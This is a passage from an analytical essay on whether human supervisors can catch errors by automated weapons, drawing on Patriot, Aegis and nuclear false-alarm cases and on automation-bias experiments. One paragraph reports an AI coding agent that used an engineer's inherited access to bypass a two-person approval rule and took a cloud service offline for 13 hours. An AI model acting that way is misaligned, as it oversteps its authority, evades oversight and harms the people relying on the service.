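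American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the rules of engagement. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributing factors, including the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the crew's training and the routes planners had given returning aircraft.

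### The Hornet

After the Tornado was lost, the Americans kept Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On 2 April, a Patriot nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre reconstructs what happened:

1. The Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The likely cause was electromagnetic interference, possibly because troops had set up their radars in a non-standard arrangement.
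2. The operators did not know that the track was false, so they switched the system from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement.
3. The battery was in auto-fire mode, in which switching it to ready gave it permission to attack any active threat. The operator either did not know which mode it was in or forgot what that meant.
4. The battery fired, and its missile hit the Hornet. Army investigators could not establish why. The missile's own seeker may have locked on to the aircraft because it was nearby.

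The Defense Science Board's summary describes a different error, in which the Patriot classified a real aircraft as a ballistic missile and fired at it. In Scharre's account, the Patriot reported a missile that wasn't there and then hit an uninvolved aircraft. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right, and the board warned that investigators often had too little data to identify the exact causes.

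On either account, the operators lost control by taking a step they thought was only preparation. They had authority over the weapon but misunderstood how that authority worked.

In a third incident in the same campaign, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

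### Did people prevent a larger fratricide?

Scharre argues that, despite these deaths, people prevented much more fratricide. During the invasion, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing airmen in both aircraft. Friendly aircraft were the targets in 18 per cent of engagements, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". But the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries attacked only a tiny fraction of the friendly aircraft within their reach.

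Human approval did not prevent the attack on the Tornado, and the halt that followed did not save the Hornet. But commanders took the whole force out of automatic operation after one mistake, and no battery went on to shoot at a series of friendly aircraft, which supports Scharre's claim. The halt may have saved lives, though it is hard to estimate how many.

The Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft in about the first three days of a campaign that lasted about 30. At that rate, we would expect roughly nine more losses in the remaining 27 days, but one event is not enough to estimate the rate precisely. If such accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of further losses runs from about 0.2 to about 50. The halt may therefore have prevented many losses or none.

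The halt also came from commanders after the accident, not from the operator who approved the shot. They could have ordered it even if the batteries had been firing without approval, as long as someone could still reach the controls. The Patriot record is therefore better evidence for keeping the power to shut down a whole fleet than for requiring approval of each attack. Commanders could easily use that power because the batteries were on the ground with crews inside. It would be much harder to use on drones already hours away and out of contact.

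The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. A largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but this campaign had about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile the Patriots engaged. The board wanted changes to the software, displays and training so that operators could oversee the system's major actions. It also recommended repairing the friend-or-foe equipment and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. Neither of these measures depends on the operator's judgement at the moment of firing.

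Some analysts think such safeguards make the usual fears about autonomy overblown. Lewis (2018) argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the real risk of fratricide and civilian casualties from these concerns is low, and that critics overstate it partly because they ignore the larger process in which militaries use force. Lewis knew the Patriot case well, having briefed the Defense Science Board on it, and he is right that a weapon's safety depends on far more than the weapon. But over Kuwait the transponder, the codes, the link to headquarters and the planned routes all failed to protect the Tornado on the same night. Having many safeguards is less reassuring if several can be out of order at once without anyone knowing.

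### Two American cruisers

People can also make the fatal error themselves. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and missiles and guided its weapons. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used.

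Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian friend-or-foe code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to distort what they saw.

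The machine was partly to blame. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty also thought an operator might have picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Still, the essential facts were available, and the crew of the Vincennes got them wrong. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

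A fully automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and had not answered repeated radio warnings, and the system would have fired if its programmers had written a rule that treated those facts as signs of hostile intent. But the crew of the Vincennes did not serve as a fail-safe, since they mistakenly attacked the airliner even though the information they had was mostly correct.

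A similar accident happened 36 years later. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carried Aegis, fired at two Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and missiles. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The cruiser's equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times (2025), citing the investigation, reports that Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The friend-or-foe system was also faulty, and the crew mistakenly believed both systems were working. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets were still in the air, and someone had tagged them as "unknown".

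The cruiser's crew would have had more information if the rest of the group had been working well together. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strikes. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

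The Gettysburg's missile hit one of the jets just after its two crew members ejected. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at the other jet, whose crew considered ejecting, then used their afterburners to accelerate. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, and it is unclear from the public account whether somebody recognised the error in that case.

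This accident is a hard test of the claim that a person who fails to stop the first wrong attack may still prevent the next. People had to decide to fire each of the two shots, and there was a pause between them. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But some people ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire, and the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The pause did not help because the people who controlled the missiles did not learn in time what the first one had hit. The two aircrews did more to limit the harm than anyone supervising the weapon.

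Investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible. According to Task & Purpose, they found his decision to engage neither reasonable nor prudent, and thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of his command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. That short summary omits the failed data link and the friend-or-foe faults, so anyone who read nothing else would think the accident was almost entirely a human failure.

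The faults extended beyond the Gettysburg. A senior officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem was "across the board", and the Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region. Many ships evidently had the same flaw, but it took a particular combination of circumstances for it to cause a shoot-down on one of them.

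### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun could aim under computer control, and early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault. The defence ministry's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. Accounts differ on whether the computer was controlling the gun when it fired.

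Campaigners and journalists have often presented Lohatla as an early killing by a robot. If the ministry was right, a broken part caused the soldiers' deaths, much as a worn part can cause an ordinary runaway gun, and we can learn nothing from the accident about how autonomous targeting fails. How autonomous the gun was is too uncertain for the accident to be used as evidence either way.

Each of the two barrels on the gun at Lohatla fires about 550 rounds a minute, so together they fire about 18 shells a second. A machine-gun crew can usually keep a runaway gun on its target, but this gun was pointing at other soldiers. Whatever the cause, people standing close to it could hardly have intervened before it killed someone.

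### False alarms of nuclear attack

People have a better record with false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms. Each time, staff compared the warning with what the satellites and radars were detecting and found no missiles. The military had already taken some precautions, such as launching fighters in 1979 and having bomber crews start their engines in 1980, but nobody fired.

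The most famous case happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report an attack to his superiors. But he thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction.

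Petrov had no proof and later said he had never been certain the alarm was false. His reasoning would have failed if a real attack had been unusually small, and someone else might have followed orders. But of these cases, his is the clearest example of a person recognising an error that the machine could not.

It is much less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows how Soviet headquarters would have treated a report of an attack. The danger was real, because relations with the United States were very bad, some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for a surprise attack, and they would have had only minutes to decide. But Petrov's superiors were also people, and they could have checked ground radars for confirmation. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country could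 have launched nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the NORAD staff had checked other sensors before deciding what to do.

These alarms were more favourable to human supervision than the Patriot cases. No weapon would fire on a warning alone, so the people on duty had to act before any harm could occur. The NORAD staff could also check other sensors, whereas the Patriot crew had only a single symbol on a screen and believed they would be the first victims if they hesitated.

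### Accidents since 2024

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war between the United States and Iran. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Commentators quickly connected the accident with automated weapons.

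An article in New Lines Magazine compared the loss of three US F-15Es with the Patriot shoot-downs, and its web address describes it as pointing to "the peril of AI systems". The evidence for that is poor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Rogoway (2026) gave a similar account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. US Central Command declined to comment on it while the investigation continued. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service had listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms friendly fire but does not establish who or what chose the targets.

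If the reports about a Kuwaiti fighter are correct, a pilot who chose when to fire each missile shot down three friendly aircraft, so we shouldn't assume that human errors stop after one attack. If a ground battery was responsible, we would need to know what mode it was in and what its crew saw. Until an inquiry reports that, we shouldn't count the incident as evidence for or against autonomous weapons.

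The opposite failure had occurred in Kuwait a day earlier, on 1 March, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relayed an Associated Press report. The Army's investigators blamed nobody and wrote that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, asked Congress for an independent investigation. Much of the evidence remains secret because the Army heavily redacted its nearly 400-page report, as CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026) describes.

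No supervisor could have corrected that failure from the screen, because the screen showed nothing to question. The failure also shows why air defence crews fire quickly. An operator who demands more proof before every shot will spare some friendly aircraft, but may let through a drone that kills people. A fair judgement of the Patriot and Gettysburg crews has to consider both dangers.

Evidence from Ukraine is harder to use. In August 2024, Ukraine lost an F-16 fighter and its pilot during a large Russian attack. A Ukrainian member of parliament said that a Patriot battery had shot the aircraft down because units had failed to coordinate, but her claim was not the finding of an inquiry. Even if she was right, we would not know whether the battery was firing automatically.

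Small attack drones leave even less evidence. Some can follow a target by themselves after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. When such a drone hits the wrong vehicle, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the pilot chose badly, the jamming sent it off course or its software locked on to something else. The explosion often destroys the electronics, and neither side wants to publish its failures. The best-known claim from an earlier war is also uncertain. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone it described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself or killed anyone that way.

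### Who fired, and who stopped it

| Case | Who or what fired | Did a person limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery, with the crew's approval | Not that night; commanders then halted automatic fire |
| Hornet, 2003 | The battery, after the crew made it ready | No |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The ship, on the captain's order | No; the crew misread the data |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship, on the captain's decision | The aircrews did; the ship's crew apparently did not |
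| Lohatla, 2007 | The gun, for disputed reasons | Apparently not |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Nothing | Yes, by checking other sensors |
| Petrov, 1983 | Nothing | Possibly |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a piloted fighter | Unknown |

The cases in the table are not a random sample, so counting them doesn't show that people usually fail as fail-safes. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to an inquiry, but when an operator checks the screen again and decides not to fire, there is no wreckage to investigate. Patriot crews may have seen friendly aircraft under the wrong symbol many times in 2003 and held their fire. If they did so in 98 cases out of 100, the public record would still consist mainly of the two in which they fired.

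The nuclear alarms have the opposite bias, because people remember Petrov for being right. If another officer had passed on a false warning and his superiors had dismissed it, he might never have become known outside the Soviet military. We can't tell from either kind of case how often supervisors catch errors, because we don't know how many errors there were.

There is also no comparison group, because none of these cases involved a weapon known to be fully autonomous. The Hornet case comes closest, since the battery fired without a separate approval, but its crew was in the control station and had just switched it to ready. We can therefore learn from these cases how supervision breaks down, but not how much worse the same failures would have been without any supervision. To find that out, militaries would need to record every time an operator overruled a system, what the system would have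 done, and whether the operator was right.

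## When can a supervisor notice a failure and act in time?

The Patriot crew that approved the shot at the Tornado had the authority to refuse, but nothing on their screen showed that the "missile" was an aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew had a pause between their two shots but did not learn in time what the first had hit. A person at the controls can therefore fail to stop a mistaken shot for several reasons, and fixing one may not help if another remains.

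Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, draw on earlier research to say what control requires beyond having someone formally in the loop. That person has to follow the machine's behaviour as it happens, make sense of it, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Responsibility matters less for the safety argument, which needs more detail about stepping in. A supervisor needs:

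- Information that reveals the fault, and not just the machine's conclusion.
- Understanding of the weapon, including which mode it is in and what it will do next. The crew in the Hornet accident lacked this when they switched their battery to "ready".
- Time to notice the fault, decide and act.
- Authority to stop the weapon without first asking someone else, and without expecting punishment for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.
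- A means of stopping the weapon that still works after the weapon has begun to fail.

In 2025, Amazon's Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes code, inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents, and found that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended heavily on how an organisation had set up the system, not only on the AI model inside it. The incidents come from public reports and mostly involve ordinary users, so they are weak evidence of how often trained crews would fail. But setup matters for weapons too, since a weapon that pauses before each attack can be much easier to supervise than one that runs the same targeting software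 without pausing.

### How much time is enough?

Even when a person is watching, Scharre expects some delay between a failure and its correction. The signal takes time to travel, and the operator takes time to realise that something is wrong and to choose a response. If we measure from the first wrong attack, the supervisor prevents the next one only if

detection time + decision time + transmission time < time until the next attack.

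Suppose a faulty drone attacks every 30 seconds. After the first attack, the supervisor takes 15 seconds to see that the vehicle it hit was friendly and 8 seconds to decide to stop the drone, and the stop command takes 2 seconds to arrive. The drone therefore stops after 25 seconds, before its second attack. If jamming delays the command by another 10 seconds, the drone attacks again before it stops. A gun that fired at a new target every two seconds would make 12 more attacks within 25 seconds, even without jamming.

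Detecting a mistake is often the slowest step, because proof may arrive only after the explosion, or never. A faster data link does not help a supervisor who thinks the attack was correct.

If the weapon waits for approval, an incoming missile can still limit the supervisor's time to decide, as can commanders who demand more attacks per day. The Patriot crew, believing a missile was incoming, had about a minute to choose. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that a faster pace leaves less time for cross-checking, and that a tidy display makes the data hard to question because it hides the layers of computation behind a recommendation.

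Automation can also reduce the number of people who look at each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, needed only 20 people to match a cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work saved was probably clerical, but some of it may have been checking targets.

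*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that operators defer to machines most in the same conditions that make autonomy militarily necessary. ARI is campaigning for a law on human involvement, so it has a stake in the claim, but the part about time follows from the inequality. People cannot keep up with a mass missile attack, which makes automation attractive but also prevents them from supervising it closely.

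### Attention and skill

Having time to act does not help a supervisor who has stopped watching. Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

People are more likely to miss signals after monitoring for a long time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, although their eyesight was fine and they understood the task.

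Making a weapon fail less often may also make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which users stopped supervising an AI agent while it was still performing as expected.

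People also lose skills they do not use. An operator who no longer identifies aircraft unaided will find it harder to tell when the machine has misidentified one. That operator may have to take over only when conditions are too difficult for the machine.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows how a sudden handover can go wrong. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and the captain returned soon afterwards, but nobody took the action needed to end the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than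 four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually or follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data, and it started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

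These pilots had full authority, working controls and several minutes to act, and their own lives depended on the outcome, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Other crews had met the same icing fault and landed safely, so people can sometimes manage a sudden handover. But the Airbus had an alert to tell its pilots that the autopilot had disconnected, whereas a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank raises no alarm, so its supervisor must first discover that something is wrong.

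### Experiments on identifying targets

The largest dataset comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some partly hidden. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

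People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The drop among those with the most background is less certain than the sample size suggests, because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both test questions about it correctly.

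Skill at the task also seemed to protect people from relying too much on the AI. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The researchers estimate that on the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

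This is encouraging for people who want to train supervisors, but the cadets differed from the civilians in more than their training. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice images right, and the civilians 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they had tested the civilians three years earlier and in nine countries. The switching rates also count only people who changed to a wrong answer. They leave out anyone whose first answer was wrong and was then confirmed by the AI, who would also have failed as a fail-safe. The test also could not measure errors of omission.

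Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection. For the cadets, the percentage is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of easier images on which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

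Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and in familiar conditions it would be sensible. But if a weapon failed in a way its testers never foresaw, a good test record would make the supervisor trust it more while it was failing.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that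 mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice was worthless, but participants could not discover that, because the picture on the screen contained no clue to the answer and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Someone who is unsure of their memory and thinks the robot is competent is not foolish to defer to it. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, people could compare the image with a guide, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the guide, but the result fits the idea that a supervisor needs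 evidence independent of the machine.

Other recent work suggests that people trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed "algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explanations from the system reduced it. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, and more detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias, though he warns against relying on a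 single study. The Australian Army Research Centre also found, in realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, that people did not always take account of information from an AI tool.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Israeli experiment, as Shereshevsky describes it, compared trust in AI with trust in human officers. But a human fail-safe has to tell good recommendations from bad ones, whether they come from an AI or an officer. Someone who approves fewer AI-recommended strikes may still approve the wrong ones, and an explanation that makes a recommendation more persuasive is harmful if the recommendation is wrong.

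High stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In a laboratory study, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deferred to a mistaken AI more when more depended on the decision, though this was only a trend. Those who took longer to decide went against the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Evidence from real operations is disputed. According to a passage from the Israeli study, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, officers in Gaza reportedly took as little as 20 seconds to approve some suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

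None of these experiments reproduced the situation that matters most for an autonomous weapon, in which a supervisor on a long watch might see one error among hundreds of correct decisions. Participants in the aircraft and drone tests received bad advice repeatedly within a few minutes. The research on consistently accurate machines suggests that a supervisor on a long watch would be more likely to miss an error than these participants were.

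### When people and machines share mistakes

Suppose a machine wrongly proposes an attack once in every 1,000 cases. If the supervisor misses a share m of those errors, the rate of wrong attacks is m/1,000. An alert supervisor who misses 5 per cent of the errors leaves one wrong attack in 20,000 cases. One who usually defers to the machine and misses 80 per cent leaves one in 1,250, which is only slightly better than having no supervisor.

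Testing the supervisor on a general set of images measures m accurately only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. If 2 per cent of scenes involve heavy snow, and the supervisor misses 60 per cent of wrong targets in snow and about 4 per cent elsewhere, an overall test gives a miss rate of about 5 per cent. But if snow also causes all of the machine's errors, the supervisor will miss 60 per cent of them.

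| Supervisor | Errors missed | Wrong attacks per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| Alert, with independent errors | 5% | 50 |
| Alert, but confused by the same scenes | 60% | 600 |
| Deferential | 80% | 800 |

In the snow example, the supervisor is trying hard but finds the same pictures difficult, so automation bias is not involved. A second kind of sensor or a report from someone on the ground would help more than telling the supervisor to concentrate.

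Shared information can also hide an error. War on the Rocks distinguishes classic automation bias from a "triage trap". In automation bias, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In a triage trap, the software has removed options before the commander knows there was a choice, so even a sceptical commander cannot choose them.

Supervisors also stop attacks that should have gone ahead. Suppose the alert supervisor wrongly stops 2 per cent of good attacks. In a million cases there are 999,000 good attacks, so this person stops 19,980 of them while preventing 950 wrong ones, or about 21 good attacks for each wrong one. The supervision is worthwhile only if a wrong attack does at least 21 times as much harm as a wrongly stopped one. That is probably true for a drone that can look again at a parked truck, but it may not be for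 a battery that has one chance to stop a missile heading for a barracks.

A ratio like this could also lead supervisors to stop intervening. Most of their interventions would be unnecessary, and after enough of them, supervisors might reasonably conclude that the machine is usually right.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping supervisors who catch few errors may do more harm than wasting their time, because they can be blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems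 that had confused them.

The Navy's short public summary of the Gettysburg accident, which listed human failings and omitted the broken equipment, comes close to what she describes. The fit is imperfect because the captain decided to fire and investigators thought his decision unreasonable. Responsibility is even less clear when an officer approves a machine's recommendation in under 90 seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, notes that published Australian doctrine has not yet set a standard for judging a commander in that position.

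In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also concluded that the policies give officials a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, since a person is supposedly checking them, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, see a similar problem in the Pentagon, where software that recommends targets has attracted little scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" about the role that people keep.

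This objection applies to supervisors who lack information, time or authority, and one reply is that militaries should provide these. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs prompted people to verify an output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Commanders can also shorten watches and limit how many weapons one person supervises. On this view, if supervision is only nominal, militaries should improve it rather than remove the supervisor.

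John Hawley's work shows how much training can help with this. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for decades and studied its crews after the 2003 shoot-downs. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced the problem to two decisions by the Army. It had automated the system's functions without thinking through what work this left for the operators, and had trained them in routine drills when they needed to learn to judge unusual situations. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

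Better training can fix part of this. Crews can learn how the system classifies a track and when it tends to be wrong, and they can practise on false alarms until they routinely question the screen. But Hawley also thought that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and intervening at the right moment. Training cannot keep someone fully attentive through hours in which nothing happens, or supply a friend-or-foe signal that never arrived. Training individuals may also have little effect on an organisation's habits. Horowitz and Kahn, citing Hawley among others, say the military's established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the accidents.

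Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system, and to submit it to public review, before relying on human oversight. For a weapon, this would mean measuring how many of the machine's errors its supervisors catch. To be 95 per cent confident that supervisors miss fewer than 5 per cent, testers would need to see them catch 59 errors in a row. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, that takes about 59,000 cases. Testers could speed this up by inserting false targets, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. But supervisors who see an error every few minutes are likely to be more alert than those who see one a month, so the test would probably overstate how many errors they would catch in real use.

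## What can limit the damage when no person can intervene?

Better training and displays help only a supervisor who can still reach the weapon. When nobody can, designers and commanders have to limit the damage in advance. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that no other safeguard works as well as a person, and whether that is true depends largely on how well they can do this.

### Why militaries take the person out

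Remotely controlled weapons depend on radio links, which an enemy can jam. Sea water absorbs most radio signals, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for much of its mission. Even when the link works perfectly, operators may be unable to keep up with a saturation attack, in which many rockets or missiles arrive together. Scharre says this is why so many countries have bought defences that can fire without waiting for approval, and he expects coordinated swarms to add to the pressure.

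Armies also run short of operators. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, a large advantage for an army with too few soldiers. Operators could also launch from farther away, which matters because Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made attacking operators a priority.

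Some people would cut the communications link between a weapon and its operators to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this a strange choice, because malware can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and the operators would then have no way to retake control. He also sees little military use for fully autonomous weapons that target people, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to authorise each shot.

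Jamming and speed call for different remedies. When a drone circling a parked truck is jammed, there is plenty of time for a person to decide but no way to contact one, whereas a ship under missile attack has people on board who only lack the time to intervene.

### What jamming had changed in Ukraine by 2026

Russia and Ukraine first looked for a link to their drones that the enemy could not jam. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more drones that trail an optical fibre. The fibre keeps the pilot in control but limits where the drone can fly.

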